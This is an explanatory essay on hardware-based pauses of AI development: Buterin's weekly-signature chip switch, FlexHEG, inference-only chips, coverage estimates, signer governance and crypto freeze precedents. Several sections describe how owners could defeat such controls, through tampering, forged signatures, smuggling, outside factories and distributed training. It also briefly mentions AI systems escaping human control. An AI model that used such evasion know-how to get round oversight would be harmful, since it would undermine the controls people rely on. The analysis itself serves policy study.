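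The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work without revealing the details. This allows what Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. Suppose a data center can do 100 units of work in a month. Its guarantee processors sign statements that 70 units went to answering customers' questions and 20 to weather simulation, and that the chips were idle for the other 10. These add up to 100, so no capacity was left for a secret training run. The operator can prove this without showing anyone its customers' questions.

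In this mode, FlexHEG only produces evidence. Outsiders can't use it to switch off chips, so anyone who wants to punish a violation has to do so by other means. The guarantee processor could also enforce rules, for example by blocking any training run above a certain amount of compute. During an emergency, such a rule could stop the development of more powerful models while hospitals kept using existing ones. If every chip had the same rule, and several states had to approve any change, the rule would treat users about as equally as Buterin's switch does.

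Owners could also bind themselves to rules without a central authority to write them. A company could lock its chips into a rule for six months, with no way to back out, and prove this to a rival that made the same commitment. Since neither would want to commit all its chips first, they could take turns committing a tenth of their chips at a time, so that neither ever risked much more than the other.

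With FlexHEG, chips could fall back to a short list of permitted uses when a licence or set of rules expired, instead of stopping completely. The list, which Petrie and colleagues compare to a "bill of rights", might allow clusters too small to be dangerous, or particular models that authorities had approved as safe. Buterin's pause would do much less damage to hospitals if chips had such a list. But someone would have to decide which programs belonged on it, and that would bring back some of the favouritism he is trying to avoid. Authorities also couldn't reliably fix a mistake in the list, since owners could refuse the update and keep using the old version.

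A guarantee processor still can't determine why someone is running a program. A search for weaknesses in a bank's software looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or steal money. A developer might also get around a limit on model size by training several smaller models and combining them. Petrie and colleagues expect the combined system to perform worse than a single large model, so limits could still work if regulators set them low enough to account for this.

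*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends developing licences and fixed sets alongside FlexHEG, as well as considering them as parts of it. A **fixed set** is a group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. If each group had 64 chips, an owner could still run many useful programs, but couldn't efficiently join 100,000 chips to train one enormous model. Fixed sets wouldn't require anyone to renew a permission, and nobody could use them to cut off a user later. They also couldn't stop systems that had already escaped human control, which Buterin wants his switch to do.

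### A pause built into what chips can do

A newer proposal, from October 2026, would make most AI chips unable to train large models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of its more than two dozen authors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. They want manufacturers to stop making chips that can train new leading models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which are designed to run existing models. These chips would be fast at the operations needed to answer a user's question but would restrict others that training requires.

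Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group, calls this a "hardwired pause". Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. Businesses could keep using AI, so the plan would cost much less than a soft pause of the same length. But it would take much longer to start, because manufacturers would first have to produce the new chips, whereas Buterin's switch could stop suitably equipped chips within a week.

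A remote off-switch would pose little risk to individual users, because inference-only chips don't need weekly permission. But Holliday says the chips could be restricted to approved models. Whoever approved the models would then have power over model developers and users who wanted a different model. Some chips might have a single model built permanently into their circuits, and nobody could withdraw that model later.

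The hoped-for pause would last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose a new leading model takes 300,000 chips to train today. By the formula for the soft pause, if efficiency triples every year, the same training would need only five chips ten years from now, which would be almost impossible to detect. If efficiency doubles every year, it would need about 290 chips, and if efficiency improves by only 50% a year, about 5,200. A decade-long pause would therefore require progress in algorithms to slow a great deal. It might, because researchers would have far fewer chips for testing new training methods, but they would also have a strong reason to look for methods that need very few.

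## Whether a chip-based pause could be built and enforced

Buterin's switch and the inference-only chips have the same limitation, which is that neither does anything about chips already in use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022, and analysts use its computing power as a unit for comparing other chips.)

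### Outgrowing the old chips

A pause could still work without anyone removing the old chips, because the world's compute is growing so fast that they would soon be a small part of it. Suppose every chip made after a certain day has the switch, and total compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, the total is *g* to the power *t* times as large, while the old chips can do only what they did at the start:

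unswitched share = 1 / gᵗ

If *g* is 2.5, the old chips make up 10% of the world's compute after 2.5 years and 1% after five. Owners also scrap old chips, which would make that share fall a little faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, estimated in a November 2026 *Data Insights* item that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. Its earlier analysis found that capacity tripled in 2025, and its chip data show average growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

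| Yearly growth in compute | Time to 90% coverage | Time to 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (average since 2022) | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 3 times (2025) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 2.6 times (latest estimate) | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 1.5 times (if construction slowed sharply) | 5.7 years | 11.4 years |

The 2.6-fold estimate is probably the best guide to the next few years. Epoch AI also finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

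The last row is awkward for Buterin, who wants the switch but also said in November 2026 that slowing the largest build-outs would probably do good. Once new chips have the switch, a slowdown would delay its coverage, because the old chips without it would remain a large share of the total for longer. A slowdown before then would help, because fewer chips would be built without the switch.

A pause can't take the world below the amount of compute it had when manufacturers introduced the switch, unless owners scrap old chips or turn them off. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that amount would be about 39 million H100-equivalents if the switch arrived in January 2027 and about 100 million if it arrived a year later. Waiting until more chips have the switch would let a pause cut a larger percentage of compute, but it wouldn't reduce the amount still running on old chips.

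Governments could order the owners of AI chips to turn them off. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a government could reach most of it through a few companies. The government could also exempt anyone it chose, which Buterin's switch is supposed to prevent, but the exemptions would apply to a shrinking part of the world's compute.

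### Owners with tools and time

The owner of a data center has the chips in his building, and during a pause he would have a strong reason to defeat the switch. The secure chips in billions of payment cards, passports and phones mostly work well, and a thief who needs a laboratory to break into one card will usually look for an easier way to steal. People trying to remove restrictions from devices they own have had much more success. They have repeatedly defeated the protections in game consoles and pay-television cards, and university researchers have extracted secret keys from server processors designed to protect data from the server's own operator.

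AI chips would be a more tempting target than any of these. A stolen bank card gives access to only one account, and the bank can cancel it. Nobody could recall a hundred thousand altered AI chips, which could be worth billions of dollars while everyone else's were off.

The weekly check has one advantage over most secure hardware because it doesn't depend on a secret inside the chip. The component holds only public keys, so the owner would gain nothing by reading them. To get around the check, he would have to alter the component on each chip or stop it from acting. If that took a technician four hours per chip, 100,000 chips would take 400,000 hours, or about 200 people working full-time for a year. A company would struggle to hide that work, although a government might manage it. A flaw in the component's software would be much worse, because one discovery might work on every chip.

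Random inspection can catch large-scale tampering without checking every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a building are altered, an inspector who examines *n* of them at random finds at least one with probability:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Inspectors who examine 60 chips in a building have a 95% chance of finding an altered one if 5% are altered, and they need to examine about 300 for the same chance if only 1% are. These numbers hardly depend on the size of the building, so a small team could check a very large one. But the inspectors must be able to recognize an altered chip, and the owner must not know they are coming. An attestation from the chip could help them recognize alterations, but it would require a secret key in the chip, which a good laboratory might extract.

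American legislators haven't yet written rules this strict. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise points out that a bill on tracking exported chips allows "periodic" inspections. An owner who can predict the inspection date can move whatever he wants to hide beforehand.

### If AI breaks the signatures

A chip made in 2028 might still be running in 2033, and the signatures that control it have to stay unforgeable for that long. If someone learned to forge them, data centers could keep running through a pause without tampering with the hardware. Having three signers wouldn't help if they all used the same kind of signature, since one mathematical discovery would break all three.

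In October 2026 Buterin warned that AI may bring such discoveries sooner than people expect. The Block, a crypto news site, reports that he was responding to Justin Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher who had urged the industry to plan for a "bunker mode". OpenAI had just published hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Drake thought someone could, in the worst case, break Ethereum's signatures within months.

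Ethereum's ordinary signatures rely on elliptic curves. Forging one requires solving a problem about points on a curve that nobody knows how to solve with today's computers. Engineers have long expected large quantum computers to solve it, so many planned to switch to signatures based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Buterin said most planning had assumed lattices would be safe, but he now thinks there is a good chance that their security "will take serious hits from the next two years of AI math". He advised developers to use larger safety margins for lattices and to prefer hash-based methods where possible.

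He was writing about crypto wallets and protocols, but the advice suits his chip switch unusually well. A hash function turns any input into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find an input that gives a chosen fingerprint. This is enough to build a signature:

1. To prepare to sign a single 0 or 1, the signer picks two long random numbers, one for each value, and publishes their hashes.
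2. To sign a 1, she reveals the random number that stands for 1. Anyone can hash it and check that the result matches.
3. To sign a whole message, she first hashes it to 256 digits, each 0 or 1, and then does the same for every digit with 256 pairs of numbers.

A forger would have to work out the signer's unrevealed random numbers from their hashes. The method doesn't use elliptic curves or lattices, which have mathematical structure that an attacker might exploit, but someone could still find a weakness in the hash function.

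Each set of pairs is safe for only one message. If the signer uses it for two different messages, she reveals both numbers in many of the pairs, and a forger may be able to use them to sign a third. This is inconvenient for a wallet that makes an unpredictable number of payments, but the three bodies would sign only once a week, so they could use set 37 in week 37 and never reuse it. A signer can combine 1,024 sets into a single 32-byte public key by hashing them together two at a time, then hashing the results the same way until one hash remains. At one signature a week, that key would last almost 20 years.

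Hash-based signatures are also large. Each takes about 17,000 bytes in this simple version, so the weekly download for three bodies grows from 192 bytes to about 50,000. That is still smaller than most photographs, and more compact hash-based signatures exist.

It would be harder to protect Buterin's optional requirement that the signatures appear on a blockchain. The people who confirm Ethereum's entries have so far signed with elliptic curves too, so a forger might be able to fake a ledger that the chip would accept. Ethereum can change its signatures, but the chips would then need an update. An owner could refuse the update, and a faulty update could stop data centers that are allowed to run. Buterin told wallet owners not to rush, because he had lost more money to botched migrations than to hackers. Manufacturers could avoid some of this risk by using hash-based signatures in the first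 chips that have the switch.

### Factories outside the agreement

So far, the coverage calculation has assumed that every new chip has the switch. Suppose instead that factories outside the agreement make a fraction *u* of new compute:

unswitched share = u + (1 − u) / gᵗ

If *u* is 5% and *g* is 2.6, reaching 90% coverage takes 3.1 years instead of 2.4, and coverage can never rise above 95%. If *u* is 10%, coverage never reaches 90%.

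China is the most important case. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column against new export controls, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. At that rate, Huawei would add about 1.1 million H100-equivalents a year if each chip were as powerful as an H100. If the world's stock of 15 million H100-equivalents grows 2.6-fold in a year, it gains about 24 million, so Huawei's share would be a little under 5%. This is only a rough guess, and other Chinese manufacturers would add to China's share. Huawei's data centers are also relatively small. The one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

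Even a 5% share for factories outside the agreement would matter a great deal during a pause. Once coverage reached 90%, those factories would have supplied nearly half of the compute outside the switch's control. If they were Chinese, any American government would be unlikely to use the switch, so the soft pause almost requires China's agreement.

Smuggling is a much bigger threat to a pause that relies on registers than to one that uses Buterin's switch. Officials can't order an owner to turn off chips they can't find, but a smuggled chip with the switch would stop in the same week as every other chip, wherever it was. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's AI compute.

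Countries in the agreement could try to stop outsiders from making advanced chips. The Match Act, an American bill, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. This could keep *u* low for some years, but it would antagonize China, whose consent a pause most needs, and might encourage it to build its own equipment. The Townhall column compares the situation with 1998, when Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites with no American parts. Companies selling chips without a switch would have a similar selling point.

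### Splitting the work into small pieces

A developer might also avoid the switch by training a model across many small sites or consumer devices that don't have one. For now, though, AI compute is very concentrated. In September 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centers covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. Even using January's smaller total, the average site had the computing power of more than 75,000 H100s. A developer would need more than 75 buildings with 1,000 H100s each to match that, all exchanging data over slower connections. Better training methods could reduce the need for fast connections, and faster laptops will eventually weaken the switch, as Buterin admits in *d/acc*.

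### "Naive" without an army?

Soon after Buterin proposed the soft pause in January 2025, a critic called it "a naive suggestion" without military enforcement, which the critic thought clearly wouldn't happen. According to Coinlive, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but replied that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult. He thought his was easier than other pauses because the crucial decisions come before the dangerous period. After that, he said, "betrayal" would mean manufacturing new hardware, which takes months of preparation, instead of secretly flipping a few switches.

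This answers one version of the objection well. Under an ordinary treaty, a government that panicked during a pause could turn its data centers back on the same afternoon. With the switch, it would have to build replacements, which would give other countries some time to notice and respond. But Buterin's answer depends on tampering being difficult. A government that had already found a way to disable the component could still restart its data centers that afternoon.

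The critic's point is stronger when applied to the years before a pause. Somebody has to persuade or force each country to install the switch when there is no emergency, and a government that expects to win the race has little reason to agree. Countries that make the best chips could refuse to sell to anyone who won't accept the switch. That would be coercion without military force, and it might work on countries with no alternative. It would work badly on China, which already makes its own chips.

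### What chips and laws can do so far

By late 2026, American legislators had moved quickly on a weaker measure than the switch, one that finds chips but doesn't stop them. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to be able to check that advanced chips haven't gone to countries such as China. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0, according to Legis1, a site that tracks legislation. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that senators put it in their version of the annual defence bill, along with the Match Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over chip exports.

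On 3 December the last committee chairman whose approval was needed accepted all three, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, and they have passed one every year for half a century.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act distinguish it from an off-switch. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says supporters want the same thing as Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It quotes a clause that bars anyone from interpreting the act as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside an approved area. The clause limits what officials can demand under this act, but Congress could still require a switch in a later one.

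Nvidia's refusal matters because its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. The company also has political influence, and in 2025 it led a successful campaign to remove another chip bill from the defence package.

Nvidia's position on tracking has softened, though. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

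On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", which specialize in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to comply with export controls. Owners install a program on their servers that sends Nvidia information about the chips. On the two newest generations, the chips can also attest that they are genuine and properly configured, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program only reads information, so Nvidia can't use it to turn anything off.

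TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the world's stock. Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, but it hasn't said how it will punish customers who don't comply.

Engineers have gone further with location checks than with many other parts of Buterin's plan. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, Dorsey (2026) notes that developers have demonstrated signal-delay checks on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia says its chips can already gather the necessary data, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

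Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. Feldgoise and two colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had compared ways of locating chips. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the delay checks did. The researchers still recommended inspections as a supplement because the delay checks have serious limitations.

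The final bill may not require either of these. Eastland writes that exporters could use location tracking or "inventory monitoring", but Feldgoise's team found that inventory tools weren't secure enough. A government preparing for a pause would need better evidence than a list kept by the owner.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This is much closer to an off-switch than anything in the current bill, but it also resembles the expiring licence that decentralists fear. Engineers who built it would solve some of the problems that Buterin's switch also poses, such as making a chip stop reliably when it lacks permission. They could later replace individual licences with one set of signatures for everyone, if governments were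 willing to give up the power to choose whose chips can run.

### What could be ready, and when

If an emergency came in 2027, governments would have to rely on ordering owners to turn off their chips. Turning off all the chips of the five largest owners would cut the world's compute by 71%, based on their share at the end of 2025. That is about a 3.4-fold cut, well short of the tenfold minimum Buterin wants. Inspectors could check whether the largest data centers had shut down, because they use a great deal of power and can't easily be moved. Inspectors would have more trouble with smuggled chips and any government that wanted to cheat.

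Building a switch into the chips would take years longer. Suppose the main chipmaking countries agreed to one in 2027 and manufacturers needed until the start of 2029 to put it in every new chip. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the switch would cover 90% of it by the middle of 2031 and 99% by late 2033. But by 2029 the world would already have about 260 million H100-equivalents without the switch, more than 17 times its total in January 2026. Each year of delay weakens an eventual pause, so people who think they may want one in the 2030s have good reason to begin the engineering now, even if they hope never to use the switch.

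Nobody has shown that a switch can survive for years in the hands of a government that wants to defeat it, or that China and the United States would both install one. Manufacturers could start testing the switch before diplomats reach an agreement by publishing the component's design, giving sample chips to laboratories in rival countries, and paying a large reward to anyone who kept a chip running without the signatures. Crypto projects already offer outsiders such rewards for finding flaws in their software. If the reward went unclaimed for several years, governments would have a better reason to trust the switch than a manufacturer's promise.

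## Who would control a pause, and how it could be abused

Even a tamper-proof switch would have key-holders. This matters more to many decentralists than any detail of the hardware, because they have spent years building systems that work without them. Buterin proposes dividing the keys among three international bodies and making it impossible to use them against anyone in particular. These measures would protect against some kinds of abuse much better than others.

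### One refusal is enough

Buterin's three-of-three rule requires all three bodies to sign for AI to continue, so any one of them can start a pause by doing nothing. A pause would be hard to break, because anyone who wanted to run chips during it would need all three signatures. Accidental pauses are also likely, since one missed signature is enough to cause one.

Suppose each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, perhaps because of a power cut or a legal dispute, and that these failures are independent. Three bodies have to sign 156 times a year between them, so the chance of at least one accidental halt is:

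1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%

If the world's AI data centers needed signatures from three bodies every week to keep running, and each body had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, the data centers would stop by mistake about once every six years. If any two signatures were enough, two bodies would have to fail in the same week. The chance of that is about three in a million each week, or roughly 0.02% a year.

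| Signatures that let chips run | Refusals that stop them | Chance of an accidental halt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All three bodies | Any one | 14% |
| The non-military body and either of the others | The non-military body, or both of the others | 5% |
| Any two of three | Any two | 0.02% |
| Any three of five | Any three | 0.00005% |

The two-of-three rule looks far better on this measure, but it needs two refusals to start a pause. Buterin requires only one of the bodies to have no military ties. If armed forces influenced the other two, those two could keep the chips running over its objections. Under three-of-three, the non-military body can stop AI even if the armed forces want to continue. The rule in the second row gives only the non-military body a veto, but it still leads to an accident about once every 20 years.

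The bodies could also make accidental halts rarer by having chips accept the previous week's signatures as well as the current ones. A three-of-three system would then halt by accident in only about 0.05% of years, assuming that a failure one week doesn't make another more likely the next. But a deliberate pause could take up to 14 days to begin instead of seven.

All these figures are too optimistic if one event can stop several bodies from signing. If the bodies all used the same software, and a cyberattack had a 0.01% chance each week of disabling it, even the two-of-three system would halt in about 0.5% of years.

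### Pressure on the signers

Each body has its offices in some country, whose government could arrest the staff, cut off their money or send them a court order. In the old Polish–Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy could end the session with his veto, and foreign powers learned that they only had to bribe one. Governments would likewise try to influence a body that can stop the world's AI. Even if that body didn't want a pause, it could refuse to sign until other governments lifted sanctions on its host country, and then make another demand.

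Suppose a determined government has a 10% chance of gaining control of any one body. Its chance of stopping the world's AI is 27% under three-of-three and 2.8% under two-of-three. Its chance of breaking a pause that the bodies have declared is 0.1% under three-of-three and 2.8% under two-of-three. The best rule therefore depends on which failure is worse. Someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone should accept some blackmail to make a pause hard to break, while someone who doubts that danger will think three-of-three invites blackmail.

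Collusion among all three bodies would pose a limited threat. If they agreed to keep signing despite an obvious danger, the world would be no worse off than it is today, when no switch exists. If they secretly signed for a friend during a pause, Buterin's optional check that the signatures are on a public blockchain would let everyone else use them too.

The all-or-nothing design also discourages a government from forcing a halt to gain an advantage, because its own chips would stop too. But this deterrent disappears if the government has chips without the switch.

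### Armies and their suppliers

Buterin prefers a technical pause to a legal one mainly because, he argues in *d/acc*, legal shutdowns can easily end up exempting the armed forces. With his hardware switch, exempting an army would require different chips, built months in advance.

From the start, armies would ask for chips without the switch, because they would not want equipment that stops working when a foreign official declines to sign. During negotiations, a government could insist on leaving the switch out of "military" chips, and later let an allied company train models on them. With this exemption, the switch would not cover the military projects that Buterin fears most.

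Even a small exemption would give its holder a large advantage during a pause. Suppose an army owns 2% of the world's compute, in chips without the switch, and a pause shuts down 99% of the rest. The army would then have about two-thirds of the compute still running. Its government would have a strong motive to press one of the signers to refuse, and to prolong the pause as long as possible.

A limit could also be openly unequal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept a cap on its hardware. Buterin objects that this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization, and thinks any limits the world has to impose on people should apply equally to everyone. His switch can guarantee equal treatment only among chips that have it, so inspectors would need access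 to military data centers before a pause. Governments have always been reluctant to allow such access.

### From data centers to laptops

If governments extended the switch to personal computers, the all-or-nothing design would still prevent officials from turning off one dissident's laptop. But the three bodies could turn off everyone's laptop at once, along with the machines that run Ethereum. The nuisance of a weekly download may not prevent this.

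A pause might extend to home computers without a political decision. Suppose a treaty defines industrial-scale hardware as any chip above a certain speed, and the fastest home graphics card runs at a tenth of that speed. If home cards get 40% faster each year, they will cross the threshold in about seven years, and the treaty will cover them unless someone amends it. A definition based on how chips connect to one another would probably last longer, because gamers don't need to link their cards to 10,000 others.

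A long pause would strengthen officials' argument for extending the restrictions to exempt laptops, because those laptops would become more dangerous every year.

### Who says the emergency has begun?

In July 2026 Buterin suggested that countries and companies agree in advance on what would justify slowing AI development. According to Srugim, an Israeli news site, he called on Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg to use their social media platforms to help reach international agreements on AI. He proposed "triggers" for a temporary halt, such as a global pandemic, a sharp rise in unemployment caused by automation, or signs that people were losing control of the technology. Development would continue as usual until one of these occurred.

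He offered this as a compromise between people who want to accelerate AI and people who want to restrain it. It is a good answer to Leahy's question to Verdon about how anyone would know when it was time for limits. An accelerationist who expects none of these disasters gives up nothing by agreeing to the triggers. But Srugim doesn't mention who would decide whether a disaster had occurred, and each of the three would be hard to judge.

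A pandemic is the easiest trigger to recognize. The World Health Organization is the obvious judge, although Buterin has criticized its slowness over Covid. But a natural pandemic is not evidence about the safety of AI, and halting AI development during one could deprive vaccine researchers of better tools. If the trigger covered only pandemics that AI had helped to cause, someone would have to establish the cause, and scientists still disagree about where Covid came from.

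Unemployment could serve as a measurable trigger for a pause, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. American unemployment rose from under 4% to over 14% in two months in 2020 because of Covid and lockdowns, and a trigger based only on the rate would have paused AI for no good reason. If the trigger also required proof that automation was responsible, economists could argue about the cause for years, and governments that wanted to keep building AI could cite the economists who blamed something else.

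Signs that a company has lost control of an AI system it built matter most, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to see because the evidence would usually be on the company's own computers. The company would have reasons to keep quiet and may not understand what it has found. Buterin wants agreements that the public can verify, which would require giving outsiders some access to the company's records before anything goes wrong.

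Without a separate judge, the three signing bodies will have to decide for themselves whether a danger is real. Suppose a real danger arises in 1% of years, and each body recognizes it 90% of the time and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other years. If one refusal is enough for a pause, the bodies catch 99.9% of real dangers, but about six out of seven pauses are false alarms. If a pause needs two refusals, they still catch 97% of real dangers, and about one pause in ten is a false alarm.

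This is a strong argument for two-of-three, but it holds only if the bodies make mistakes independently. If they all read the same misleading report, a second opinion adds little. Someone who believes that missing a single danger could mean extinction might reasonably prefer the extra 2.7 percentage points, even with six false alarms for every real one.

### How crypto has used its own brakes

Crypto developers have faced a smaller version of this problem for a decade. Many of the programs that people use to lend or exchange cryptocurrency have a pause function, which lets a few key-holders block transactions while programmers fix a flaw. Without this function, no one could stop a thief from emptying the program, but users have to trust the key-holders not to misuse it.

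The best-known intervention was on a network with no such brake. In 2016 investors put about $150 million in ether into The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on Ethereum. On 17 June someone exploited a flaw in the program to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. The fund's rules prevented the thief from spending it for several weeks, during which the community argued over whether to rescue the investors. Opponents said that people had agreed to be bound by the code, and that reversing one theft would lead to requests to reverse others.

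On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a program where investors could reclaim it. Buterin supported the change. Opponents kept running the old software, which left the theft in place, and their version of the ledger survives as a separate cryptocurrency, Ethereum Classic.

The rescue succeeded because most people chose to join it, and the minority could leave. Under Buterin's switch, a data center owner who thought a pause was a mistake couldn't carry on with other dissenters, because his chips would stop. Allowing dissenters to leave would defeat the purpose of a pause, but if they can't leave, decentralists have good reason to demand more protection against the signers than against a cryptocurrency's developers.

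A halt in October 2022 was closer to what Buterin proposes, since it stopped honest users along with the thieves. Someone exploited a link between BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and another network, stealing $100–110 million by early estimates. The head of the exchange Binance then wrote that "we have asked all validators to temporarily suspend BSC", as Fortune (2022) reported. Control was formally divided among the validators, who run the computers that confirm new entries, but a request from Binance's side was enough to halt the network. Three international bodies might also act as one if they all depended on the same government for money or intelligence.

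Ethereum's secondary networks, which process transactions more cheaply and record the results on Ethereum, have tried to formalize their emergency controls. One of them, Arbitrum, has a 12-member Security Council that can change the network's core programs immediately if nine members sign. For non-emergency changes, a proposal reviewed by the auditing firm ChainSecurity would raise the threshold from seven signatures to nine.

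The council used its emergency power in April 2026, after thieves took tokens worth about $292 million from a project called KelpDAO on the 18th. According to CryptoPotato's *Arbitrum Freezes $70 Million in ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*, the council moved 30,766 of the thieves' ether to a frozen wallet at 11:26 pm New York time on 20 April. The ether was worth $71 million, roughly a quarter of the loss.

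Council members found the decision difficult. index.vn reports that Steven Goldfeder, a co-founder of the company that develops Arbitrum, said the council at first leaned towards doing nothing. Griff Green, a council member, described "countless hours of debates" in a post quoted in Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026). Law enforcement also helped the council identify the thief, which some decentralists would find more worrying than reassuring.

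Some people on X asked how anyone could still call the network decentralized. Replies to the council's notice, Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), were mostly grateful, but several asked for published rules on when the council may act and who can request it. One commenter, Robby Greenfield, compared the council with Aave, a lending program whose users vote on changes. He wrote that Aave's process was too slow to adjust its safety settings during the same incident, while about $8 billion was at risk. He agreed with the freeze but wanted emergency powers to have a defined scope and an expiry date.

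Greenfield also pointed out that the council changed a core program to let itself send transactions in someone else's name, used this ability to move the thieves' ether, and changed the program back, all in a single step. Nothing in the software limits the ability to recovering stolen money.

Anyone who could update the secure component in AI chips would have a similar power. An update could turn the switch into a system of licences for individual chips, which would let the signers stop a single company's work. Manufacturers could make the component impossible to update, but then nobody could fix a flaw in it or replace the key of a body that a government had captured.

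Arbitrum's record suggests that repairs would be needed. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an urgent fix that the council completed about two hours after learning of the problem, and the foundation's notice of 24 May 2026 describes another that took almost three days. The number of signatures required for an update therefore matters at least as much as the number chips need each week.

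On Arbitrum, nine of 12 people must agree to intervene, whereas any one of three bodies could stop the world's AI. To match Arbitrum's threshold, the chips could run on any four signatures from a group of 12, so that nine members would have to refuse to sign before the chips stopped. But any four members could then keep AI running through a pause, and a single alliance of countries might easily include four of them.

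### Starting again

The largest test of crypto companies' ability to freeze funds came on 29 October 2026, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance. Analysts attributed the theft to North Korea, according to CNA's *Binance freezes assets after US$6.3 billion heist, crypto industry's biggest*. Tether and Circle, which issue tokens worth a dollar each, can block any wallet that holds their tokens. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) says that Tether froze $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. The thieves still had about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which have no issuer to freeze them.

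But some of the stolen ether was on Arbitrum, whose council could freeze it. The council acted at 00:08 UTC on 30 October, about four hours after the theft began, compared with two days in April. The cases differ, since Binance is a well-known company and could report the theft at once. Still, the faster response is consistent with critics' worry that the April freeze would set a precedent.

Returning the money has been much slower. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Binance asked for it on 5 November and that the token-holders' binding vote was due to end on 4 December, five weeks after the freeze. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the proposal had 160.6 million votes in favour, just above the 150 million needed for a quorum. Even a successful vote wouldn't release the money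 immediately, because a waiting period would follow and a court in Abu Dhabi had issued an injunction naming the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets.

Binance also offered to pay, without limit, any legal costs that council members incurred because of the freeze or the return. The offer is understandable, since few people would take a job that might bankrupt them. But a signer of AI permissions would face far larger claims, and the parties best able to cover them would be governments and AI companies with a stake in the decision.

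Ending an AI pause would probably be harder still. If all three bodies had to sign before AI could restart, any one of them could prolong the pause indefinitely by not signing. A body that signed would be blamed if a disaster followed, while if it kept refusing, people might die for lack of a medicine that AI would have helped discover, but nobody could identify the victims. Buterin complains that drug regulators already give too little weight to such deaths, and the signers would have the same incentives.

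The all-or-nothing design helps a little, because a long pause would also hurt the signers' own countries, which would press them to end it, but it doesn't set an end date. The expiry date Greenfield asks for is harder to build into a chip than to write into a policy. Governments might want the chips to restart after two years unless the bodies signed an order to extend the pause, but then the owner of a data center could keep that order from reaching his chips, and they would restart.

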